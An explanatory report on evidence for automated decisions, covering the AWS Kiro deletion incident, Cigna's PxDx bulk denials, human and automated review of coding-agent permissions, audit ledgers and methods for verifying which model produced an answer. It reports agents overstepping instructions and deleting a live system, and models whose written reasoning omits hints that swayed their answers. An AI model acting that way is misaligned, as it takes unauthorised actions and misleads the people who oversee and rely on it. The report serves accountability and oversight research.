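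According to the legal publisher Mondaq, proposed Rule 707 would require a party offering machine-generated evidence to establish the system's methodology, the quality of its data and its reliability, as an expert witness must under Rule 702. This would put the burden on the party relying on the evidence, whereas the English presumption initially puts it on the party challenging the evidence. The proposal excludes "simple scientific instruments".

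How the rule would treat logs is less clear. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the law professor Andrea Roth suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions". Under that wording, a Horizon shortfall would arguably count, because the software calculates it from other figures. A log entry recording that an engineer's role deleted a system probably would not, although a model's finding about who caused the deletion might. Much of the evidence in disputes about agents could therefore fall outside the rule.

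Critics also doubt that the rule would keep out bad evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, argues that it would encourage parties to introduce unreliable material. Others worry that the rule would help parties present AI evidence without a human expert. Roth replies that parties can already do that. If so, a reliability test should be an improvement, provided judges apply it strictly.

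The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules approved proposed Rule 707 for public comment in spring 2025, and by May 2026 it had held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommends no action for now. The committee has revised the text and plans to study it further, along with the problem of deepfakes. Rule 707 remains a proposal and is not among the amendments open for comment from August 2026 to February 2027, according to a notice from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana.

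### What separate identities would have changed

AWS could have given Kiro its own identity and recorded the engineer as the person it was acting for. The log would then have shown whether the agent or the engineer sent the command to delete the system. Investigators would still have needed the engineer's instructions and any request for approval to find out what the engineer had agreed to. A separate identity alone would not have prevented the interruption, because an agent with the same broad role could still have deleted the system. AWS might have prevented it by giving the agent fewer permissions than the engineer, or by requiring a second person to approve anything the agent did to a live system.

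At the Post Office, separate identities would have helped most with remote access. If each inserted transaction had carried the name of the Fujitsu employee who inserted it, a subpostmaster could have asked that person to explain it. Prosecutors could also have used a complete record to show that nobody at Fujitsu had touched a particular account. A system outside the employees' control would have had to record the names, because people with the APPSUP role could change almost anything else.

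When a bug in Horizon produced a false shortfall, the log could show the wrong amount of money even if it correctly recorded who had used the counter. Better user identities would not have fixed this. To show that the shortfall was false, the subpostmaster needed Fujitsu's records of known errors.

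## Approvals without review: Cigna's bulk denials

Horizon recorded that subpostmasters had accepted figures they had no means of disputing. In the complaint against Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, the dispute is about whether doctors looked at patients' claims before signing the refusals. Cigna's records name those doctors, who, unlike the subpostmasters, had the authority to decide otherwise.

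### How PxDx works

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former executives told ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, that a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process. A nurse typically screened the claim, and then a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, reviewed it. Cigna often found it cheaper to pay for low-cost tests than to refuse them.

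More than a decade ago, Cigna introduced a quicker process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis":

1. Cigna lists the diagnoses for which it considers a test or treatment medically necessary.
2. After treating a patient, the patient's doctor submits a claim with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis.
3. Software compares the codes with the list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically.
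4. If they do not match, the software sends the claim to a medical director, in a batch of up to 50.
5. The medical director signs the denials electronically, and Cigna sends the patient a letter.

Cigna sent one such letter to Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, refusing to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although they probably could not have shown one without a test. An outside reviewer then read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

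### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

ProPublica and its partner, The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours.

At 1.2 seconds per claim, one doctor working full time could have processed all 300,000 claims in two and a half weeks. At one minute per claim, the work would have taken 5,000 hours, which is about fifteen doctors working full time for two months.

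Cigna disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds, but a company scorecard provides another way to estimate the time available for each claim. According to the scorecard, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even working eight hours a day on nothing else, including weekends, the doctor would have had an average of 14 seconds for each claim. This estimate depends only on the count being right. Former Cigna doctors said the scorecard's figures were total denials, and Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about them.

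Timestamps can cast doubt on approvals in the same way. Each denial carries a doctor's name and a time, and looks like a decision about one patient until the records are sorted by time and fifty denials signed in the same second look like one click. A former Cigna doctor described denying claims in batches: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." The average of 1.2 seconds per denial is slower, at one minute for a batch of 50.

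The average could also hide differences between claims, because some doctors may have read certain claims carefully and signed the rest unread. ProPublica does not explain how Cigna measured the time. If the clock ran only while the signing screen was open, it would have missed any reading done beforehand.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for about 50 common, inexpensive services, such as vitamin D tests and chemical peels. In a longer statement, Cigna makes several further points:

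- The software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims.
- Patients have already had the treatment, so nobody goes without care. Those who used a doctor in Cigna's network should not receive a bill.
- The patient's doctor can correct the diagnosis code and resubmit the claim, or appeal.
- Medicare, the federal insurance programme, and other insurers use similar processes.
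- Savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans Cigna runs, and medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

Cigna also denies that PxDx uses artificial intelligence, machine learning or an algorithm. It is right about AI, at least in the usual sense, because the software only compares codes with a list, though most programmers would call that an algorithm. The label matters little here, since a doctor can sign a simple program's output without reading it as easily as an AI model's.

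Cigna says a physician individually reviews each claim that does not match, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says its doctors checked the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before signing. It says they could work quickly because the policies already reflected the medical evidence.

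This reasonably explains why a review might be short. More than 200 diagnoses justify a vitamin D test under Cigna's policy, and if a claim lists none of them, the doctor may have little left to decide. But the software has already checked the claim for those diagnoses. A doctor can add something by considering the particular patient, but former employees said Cigna's medical directors did not see patients' records, though the outside reviewer who reversed van Terheyden's denial did.

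Cigna's account of the purpose is also partly convincing. If the 300,000 denials were the 6% of claims that the software did not pay, PxDx paid about 4.7 million claims in those two months without making anyone wait for a doctor. But in a 2014 presentation obtained by ProPublica, Cigna considered adding to PxDx a nerve test for which it was then paying every claim. The company expected to refuse 17,800 of these claims a year and save $2.4 million. PxDx could not have increased approvals for that test. Medicare's system also differs from PxDx, according to ProPublica, because it automatically rejects wrongly coded claims but does not refuse payment on medical grounds.

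### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Under their insurance plans, a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors had done this by signing the denials. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the plans did not allow an algorithm to make the decision even if a medical director "pushes the button".

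Judges must assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked, but it does mean that the signature alone is not enough. The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that covered their treatment. Some of them could continue with claims for breach of Cigna's duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, and for unfair competition under California law.

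Three of the six patients lost both of those claims because of a missing record. A Cigna medical officer testified in writing that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that Cigna had no such letters for these three. The patients replied that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence. As with the missing grant for Alvarez's email, inferring from the missing letters that PxDx was not used is sound only if the file of letters is complete, and Cigna could check this much more easily than the patients could. Another plaintiff alleges that a 2016 letter mentioned PxDx. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies sending that letter. If the plaintiff can produce it, there will be reason to doubt that Cigna's records are complete.

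The unfair competition claim relies on a California statute that allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The statute sets no minimum time for a review. ERISA overrides many state laws on employee benefits but exempts laws that regulate insurance, and the judge held that the California statute was exempt. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that Maryland law requires company doctors to be objective and flexible, and that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply.

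The case is still far from trial. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers were sharing witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut. The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the two remaining plaintiffs to ask to represent other patients. The court had earlier scheduled a trial for November 2027.

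### What the approver saw, and for how long

Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked basic information about the patient, whereas Cigna maintains that doctors had what they needed. To settle this dispute, a log would first have to preserve what was on the doctors' screens.

The same problem affects people who supervise AI agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and counted 31 in which the approval request had told the user too little. Such a request might show only the command "python3 setup.py", which runs whatever code the file contains. A log of that request would prove that even a careful user could not have known from it what they were approving. A log of a clear request would still not show what the user understood.

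Timing is better evidence that a review didn't happen than that one did. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person can read about five words in 1.2 seconds, which is too little time to read a patient's file. But if a screen stayed open for ten minutes, the doctor may have read the file or been away from the desk. The log should record when each item appeared and whether the reviewer opened the documents behind it, because the time of the click alone doesn't show when the review began.

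### How often the approver disagreed

A reviewer who never disagrees may be inattentive, or may be reviewing proposals that are nearly always right. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If 30 of every 1,000 requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would reject those 30 and approve 97%. Someone who rejected 30 requests at random would have the same approval rate but would catch only about one of the harmful ones. An investigator therefore needs to know which requests were harmful as well as the approval rate.

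Appeals provide some of that information, but they are not a random sample. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. According to ProPublica, a congressional committee chair pointed out that about 80% of appeals against a different kind of Cigna denial succeeded. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials is probably lower than 80%.

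Disagreement is more informative if reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, had medical experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's advice. The advice led them to change their answer to the main question, whether the proportion was above 25%, in 67 of 560 assessments. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a right answer in 38. Time pressure did not make them abandon right answers more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. A PxDx doctor sees only claims that the software has already marked for denial, so the log cannot show what the doctor would have decided without the software.

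The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. This finding is relevant to PxDx, where a doctor could agree with 50 denials in one click but would presumably have had to deal with any exception separately.

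People do not always defer to machines. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the US public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. An investigator should therefore not assume that someone rubber-stamped a decision merely because a machine proposed it, and should also consider how many decisions the person had to make and how much effort it took to disagree.

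### Whether the approver caught planted errors

The most direct test of a reviewer's attention is to insert an error and see whether they notice it. Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code on programming tasks. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

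Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. This may partly explain the low overall rate, but it less obviously explains why the rate fell as requests accumulated.

People did much better in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked roughly 60% of those seven. They may have been more alert because the agent overstepped so often, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous request among many harmless ones.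 An employer that tests its reviewers by planting errors too often could therefore overestimate their vigilance on an ordinary day.

An insurer can learn little about a reviewer from one planted error. A reviewer who catches a proportion *q* of errors has a (1 − *q*)ⁿ probability of missing *n* in a row, so one who catches half has a 50% chance of missing one error but a 3% chance of missing five. Five misses in a row would be good evidence that the reviewer usually signs without checking, but would not prove that the reviewer had failed to read a particular patient's claim. The insurer would also have to remove the false claims before anyone received a letter.

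### Each action or a limited batch

The fall in Anthropic's test supports Zhao's case for batch approvals, and so does the way users avoid constant requests. By June 2026, about 43% of Claude Code's active command-line users had created rules that in practice let the agent run almost any code. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, users had switched off approval requests or accepted them automatically. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that supervision varies with trust, the apparent risk, time and fatigue.

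People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Users probably reject some plans because they prefer another approach, not because they noticed a danger, so the difference does not prove that they would catch more harmful actions by reviewing plans.

PxDx shows that batches can also make careless approval easier. Batch approval works best when everything that matters is visible and the same for each item. Alvarez could sensibly approve one document for five named recipients in a single decision, if the grant covered only that document and those recipients. Claims from fifty patients with different medical histories are poorly suited to batch approval, even if they all lack the same code.

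Standing rules are not an easy substitute for case-by-case approval. Some of Yan's participants set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. They blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than participants who were asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they individually approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well rules that allow or forbid actions outright would work if people were willing to set them.

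In Anthropic's test, automated review blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the human testers, who caught only six that it missed. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" some work without agreeing to a destructive command. When such a check replaces a person, the log shows that software classified the action as authorised, and an investigator has to look in the original instructions for evidence that a person authorised it.

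Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That division of labour seems sensible if there are few enough requests for people to read, and if the log records what the reviewers saw.

### The privacy cost of checking reviewers

Records detailed enough to show that an employee approved decisions without properly reviewing them also track that employee's work minute by minute, and a manager can use them to demand speed. Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a decision on whether to authorise treatment in advance, according to a ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance. Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed cases for Cigna, recalled colleagues protesting that they could not do the work well in that time. Newser reports that Cigna called Day a "disgruntled" former employee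 and denied that its policies were designed to encourage denials.

Timing records are meant to reveal rushed reviews, but they will encourage rushing if reviewers lose their jobs for being slow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that targets for the volume of work should not harm the careers of reviewers who override a system. An insurer could also give individual timings only to an auditor outside the reviewers' line of management, and delete them once the period for appeals and lawsuits has passed.

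Planted errors are less intrusive than recording everything on a reviewer's screen, because they require only the reviewer's decisions on a few test cases. Reviewers should still know that their employer plants errors. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour, and most still approved the dangerous command.

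## Reconstructing a past decision: a bank's mortgage assistant

Cigna's software compares codes with a list, so if the company kept the list, it can work out later why the software marked a claim for denial. Advice from a language model is harder to trace because it depends on the model, its instructions, its settings and the data it looked up, and developers may have changed all of these by the time someone complains.

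*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank whose assistant, BankGPT, answers customers' questions about mortgages, while loan officers make the lending decisions. The bank chose a model from an outside provider and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on customer service transcripts and the bank's mortgage policies. Engineers wrote its instructions, connected it to current rates and eligibility rules, and released it to some customers. Months later, a loan officer passed on a complaint. A customer had followed the assistant's advice, and the bank's underwriters had then said the recommended mortgage was unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile.

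The bank needs to know which version of the model gave the advice, what instructions and settings it used, and who had approved them. Ojewale and colleagues observe that organisations often scatter this information across training tools, release logs, configuration files and emails. They propose keeping it in one hash-chained ledger.

### A ledger for the life of a model

The ledger covers four kinds of event:

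- **Development:** training runs, evaluations and saved models, with the versions of the data and code behind them.
- **Deployment:** what went live, when and for which users, and any later change to the instructions or settings.
- **Operation:** requests and replies, triggered safeguards, and incidents.
- **Decisions by people:** approvals, risk waivers and attestations. A risk waiver allows a departure from a normal control, for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a formal statement, for example that testing was complete.

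Every entry records an event identifier, the time, the system, the actor, the type of event, the details, the previous entry's hash and its own hash, and can also include a signature. Three more fields identify the model, the dataset and the deployment, which link people's decisions to technical versions. An approval lists the models, datasets or deployments it covers, along with the person responsible, the reasons, any conditions and the supporting documents. A search for one model therefore returns both its training run and the approval to release it. A regulated industry could add rules that a program can check, such as requiring an approval before every deployment.

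Here is an invented chain for the bank, with some fields omitted and the hashes shortened.

| Date | Event | Actor | Details | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Approval | Model risk committee | Base model B-4 and dataset D-7, for mortgage support | GENESIS | 3a91 |
| 20 January | FineTuneEnd | Training software | Model M-1, made from B-4 and D-7, with a hash of its files | 3a91 | c07e |
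| 2 February | Evaluation | Testing software | M-1 with prompt T-3; no test cases with irregular income | c07e | 58d2 |
| 9 February | Approval | Head of mortgages | M-1 with T-3, for 10% of web customers | 58d2 | e416 |
| 10 February | DeploymentCompleted | Release software | Deployment P-1, running M-1 with T-3 | e416 | 09bb |
| 3 March | RiskWaiver | Duty manager | P-1 may use prompt T-4 without a new evaluation until 17 March | 09bb | 7d25 |
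| 3 March | ServingConfigChanged | Release software | T-4 replaces T-3 in P-1 | 7d25 | a1f8 |
| 24 March | InferenceResponseMetadata | Serving software | P-1, with a hash of the assistant's reply | a1f8 | 62c3 |

The customer's conversation took place on 24 March. The last entry records the deployment as P-1, and the earlier entries show that P-1 was running model M-1 with prompt T-4 that day. Nobody had evaluated T-4, and the waiver that allowed it had expired a week earlier. If the ledger is complete, the bank has found a breach of its own controls. It does not yet know whether T-4 caused the bad advice, since T-3 might have produced the same recommendation.

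The log entry for the conversation needs to include the deployment's identifier as well as the time. During a gradual release, two versions may answer different customers at the same moment, so the time alone would not show which version this customer used.

### How the ledger works, and its limits

The design has three layers. In the first, small programs called emitters are attached to the software that trains, releases and runs the model. They write entries automatically, and people record their decisions with a separate tool. The second layer stores the entries in an append-only log. The third lets an auditor verify the chain of entries, filter it by model or date, and export part of it. A provider that will not share its whole log can publish signed references to particular entries, with a few details such as the model's version and hash. The bank could then connect its own log to the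 provider's records of the base model.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version in Python. By default, it logs conversations as hashes of the requests and replies, with an optional short preview. If the customer kept an exact copy of the reply, the bank could confirm that it matched the hash. But nobody can recover the advice from its hash, so the bank also needs a transcript.

The researchers acknowledge that the ledger records the order of events but not whether one caused another. A busy service may generate millions of entries, and assistants often combine several models and search tools, so someone has to match up their logs. Detailed logs can also expose customers' data or be used to monitor staff. Whoever installs the Python version has to set up encryption and access control.

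The design also shares two weaknesses with earlier ones. The paper says replaying the hash chain can confirm that nobody has cut the log short, but this requires an outside checkpoint. Like the Agent Flight Recorder, the tool for recording approvals accepts whatever name is typed in for the person responsible.

### Why the same question can get a different answer

Suppose the bank has the transcript and can still run M-1 with prompt T-4. If the bank asks the customer's question again as a test and the assistant gives different advice, this does not prove that the transcript is false or that the bank has the wrong model.

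A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token, and the software uses these scores to choose one. The choice is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same question should produce the same answer every time.

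*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test of this expectation. The company gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

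The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

The order changes because a server handles many customers' requests in a batch. To keep its processors busy, the software divides long sums differently for small and large batches. The scores for one customer's question therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. This usually doesn't affect which token is chosen, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one scores higher, and every later token then builds on a different text.

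Thinking Machines points out that the calculations a model uses to generate text generally don't depend on the order in which parallel processors finish their work. When the company repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times with the same data, the results were identical. Many engineers had blamed the processors' unpredictable finishing order for inconsistent outputs.

Its remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were the same, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the remedy and 42 seconds with an improved one. A bank could probably accept the slower speed for a mortgage assistant, where the number of conversations is modest and a dispute may be expensive.

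### What an exact replay needs

The remedy helps an investigation only if the bank was already using it on 24 March. Installing it afterwards would make new answers repeatable, but they might all differ from the one the customer received. For an exact replay, the bank would also need to have kept:

- the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, at the same numerical precision;
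- everything the model read, including its full instructions, the earlier conversation, and the rates and eligibility rules as they stood that day;
- the temperature and other settings for choosing tokens, and, at temperatures above zero, the seed that generated the random numbers;
- the versions of the software, and the type and arrangement of the processors.

The ledger identifies most of these items but does not necessarily contain them. An entry that names prompt T-4 is of little use if someone has overwritten the text of T-4. If a provider hosts the model, the bank also depends on that provider to keep old versions. Keeping every conversation conflicts with Ojewale and colleagues' advice to prefer metadata to raw text to protect privacy. The bank could reduce this conflict by encrypting transcripts and deleting them once the deadline for complaints has passed.

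The bank can still learn from an inexact replay. It could run the conversation many times with each prompt, T-4 and T-3, keeping everything else the same. If T-4 led to the unsuitable mortgage in nearly every run and T-3 in almost none, the unapproved change would very probably explain the complaint. If both prompts led to it equally often, the bank should look elsewhere, perhaps at the lack of irregular incomes in the evaluation. The bank would learn more about the cause from this comparison than from a single exact replay, which would show only that the system could repeat the mistake.

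### What a signature on a model proves

The ledger attributes the advice to M-1, but the bank's own software wrote that entry. A customer who distrusts the bank, or a bank that distrusts its provider, may want better evidence.

Model signing establishes where a model's files came from. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. A program lists the files that make up the model, such as its weights and configuration, with a hash for each. The publisher signs the list, and recipients check the signature and recompute the hashes. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

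A signature on the base model would show the bank that it had received the files the provider released. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the bank itself would have to sign M-1. Neither signature shows which model a server loaded on 24 March, much less which one wrote a particular reply. The serving software could check the signature each time it loads a model and log the result, but that log would still be the bank's own record.

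### Checking a recorded answer against a model

Someone who has the weights can test whether a recorded answer fits the model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without generating a new answer. The tester runs the recorded text through a trusted copy of the model and compares each token with the one the copy would have generated at that position. The copy always continues from the recorded text, so one early difference, such as "Queens" instead of "New York City", doesn't affect the comparison of later tokens.

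Suppose the record contains token *t*, but the trusted copy would have chosen token *u*. Let *ℓ* be the copy's score for a token, *g* the random number that the original seed assigns to it, and *T* the temperature. The discrepancy is

δ = (*ℓ*(*u*) + *T g*(*u*)) − (*ℓ*(*t*) + *T g*(*t*)).

If the tokens are the same, δ is zero. A rounding error produces a small δ, because it can change the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. The checker averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the average for runs known to be honest.

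In the researchers' tests, the two choices agreed for more than 98% of tokens when the provider had followed the specification. After 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly detected a cheaper version of a model with weights compressed to four bits each. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, which compressed only the data the model stores about earlier tokens. More than 95% of tokens can still match after a small change like this.

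A single mortgage answer might therefore be long enough to show that a much cheaper model wrote it, but probably not to show a small change in settings. Differences in hardware make small changes even harder to detect. When one model's runs at the advertised settings came from two types of processor, the standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the advertised 1.0.

Another version of the method compares fingerprints of the model's internal calculations and can detect four-bit compression after two tokens. The provider has to save these fingerprints when it generates the answer. They can show that the model processed a text, but not that it generated the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run the real model over it and save genuine fingerprints.

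### When only the provider has the weights

If the bank rents a model whose weights are secret, it cannot run these checks. It could look for signs of a substitution in the text alone, but the results vary greatly. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple text classifier was almost perfect at detecting compressed versions of the larger of two Llama 3 models, but about as good as guessing with the smaller one. The classifier also picked the right provider out of nine only 13% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Such tests usually need fresh answers, which would come from the model running now, not the one from March.

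A cooperative provider could run the model on trusted hardware, which protects the computation and produces a signed statement of what software ran. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites a slowdown of less than 7% for most requests on one generation of NVIDIA chips, while *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites about 20%. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a provider that doesn't want outsiders to check its model can leave the feature off.

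Guo and colleagues propose spot checks instead. The provider publishes a hash that commits it to a model. With each reply, it also commits to a record of the scores behind the tokens, at about a kilobyte per token. An auditor sends ordinary-looking questions, so the provider cannot tell in advance which ones are tests. The auditor waits for each reply before asking the provider to prove how far the recorded scores were from those the promised model would give.

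In their experiments, the check flagged between 42% and 99% of answers from a smaller substitute model, but only between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from a compressed version of the right one. The low rate matters less than it seems, because the auditor can repeat the check. Suppose a provider cheats on one request in ten, and each cheating answer has a 1% chance of detection. After 3,000 audits, the probability of catching at least one is

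1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.01)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The researchers used a statistical model to extrapolate a false accusation rate below one in 100,000 requests, since they tested only a few thousand requests and wrongly flagged none. Keeping the records slowed the service by no more than 1%. Proving one audited answer took 400 to 900 times as long as generating it, which is practical only because audits are rare. According to the abstract, the method needs no trusted hardware, but the prototype computed its proofs in a protected area of a processor.

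Spot checks are indirect evidence in the mortgage complaint. They might show that the provider was generally honest in March, but not that it used the right model for this customer. The auditor asks for each proof immediately after the reply, and the provider may delete the records if nobody asks in time.

### A proof for one answer

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves cryptographically that a particular model produced a particular reply from a particular prompt, down to the last rounding decision. The bank could store a proof of the customer's conversation with the transcript, and anyone could check it years later without the model's weights. The calculation is exactly repeatable, so a provider that has kept the weights, the prompt and the seed should also be able to produce the proof after a complaint.

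For a model with 32 billion parameters and a text of 4,096 tokens, generating the proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, between 41 and 50 times as long as running the model. It cost an estimated 6.4 cents. Checking the proof took 19 seconds. Each proof is 135 megabytes, which is too large to send with every reply, but a bank could easily store a few thousand.

The larger drawback may be reduced accuracy. The system avoids rounding differences by replacing the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, and the provider has to serve this altered model to customers. The altered model's most likely next token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions in a standard test text. Two other models scored up to 1.7 percentage points lower on exam-style questions after the same change. The proofs also leak information, and about 20,000 of them would be enough to reveal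 the weights, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public.

According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve system hides the weights and works with a much larger model, with 400 billion parameters. But by default each proof checks only one token, which is far too little to settle a dispute about a mortgage recommendation.

Other researchers reduce the work by proving only a random sample of the calculation. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, committed to 163 segments of a 70-billion-parameter model's calculation, then proved five of them. This took 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46 seconds. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, uses sampling to check a provider's ordinary arithmetic, so the altered model isn't needed. At the default settings, however, a provider could skip almost half of the calculation and still pass. That limit is reasonable for catching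 a provider that saves money by using a cheaper model, but a customer disputing one answer would want a stricter one.

All of these methods are meant to identify which model answered. Even perfect proof that M-1 recommended the mortgage would not show that M-1 was suitable for the job, or why it recommended that product.

### Do models disclose what influenced them?

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If the bank logged this text, an investigator might read that the assistant recommended the mortgage because the customer had a stable income. But the text may leave out something that affected the recommendation more.

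Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model changes its answer to B, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

In tests of this kind that Anthropic published in 2025, disclosure rates were as low as 25% for its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young then tested 12 more models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs. When a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. They acknowledged hints about the user's opinion 53.9% of the time. The true rates could be a little higher, because some answers may have changed by chance, leaving the model with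 nothing to disclose.

Because the results vary so widely, a bank cannot apply one model's figure to another. Even in the best result, one influence in ten went unmentioned, and newer models than those tested are now in use.

Suppose the mortgage customer had written, "My brother has an interest-only loan and I think that's the best kind." The assistant recommended an interest-only loan, and its logged reasoning mentioned only income. The investigator initially thought there was a 30% chance that the remark had influenced the recommendation. If the model discloses such influences 53.9% of the time and never reports one that was absent, the omission lowers that probability to about 16%. If it discloses them only 25% of the time, the probability falls to 24%. The omission is some evidence that the remark had no effect, but not enough to rule out its influence.

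### What a logged explanation is evidence of

An intact log can prove that the model wrote a certain explanation at a certain time, and hashes and signatures can reveal later changes to the wording. But the harness recorded only the text, not the calculation that produced it, so the log can't prove that the explanation is accurate.

The order of the text can also mislead, because a model's answer may already be fixed before it produces the reasoning that appears first. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research on "Reasoning Theater", which examined models' internal activity and found that the answer was sometimes fixed early and the models went on producing reasoning.

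Logged reasoning is still worth keeping. If the assistant wrote that the customer earned 80,000 a year when the customer had said 38,000, the investigator has a specific error to follow up. A statement that the brother's loan affected the recommendation would also be a good lead. The bank can test either explanation by rerunning the conversation with one change. It could correct the income in one set of runs and delete the remark about the brother in another. If deleting the remark makes the assistant stop recommending an interest-only loan, the remark influenced the recommendation, regardless of what the assistant wrote in its reasoning.

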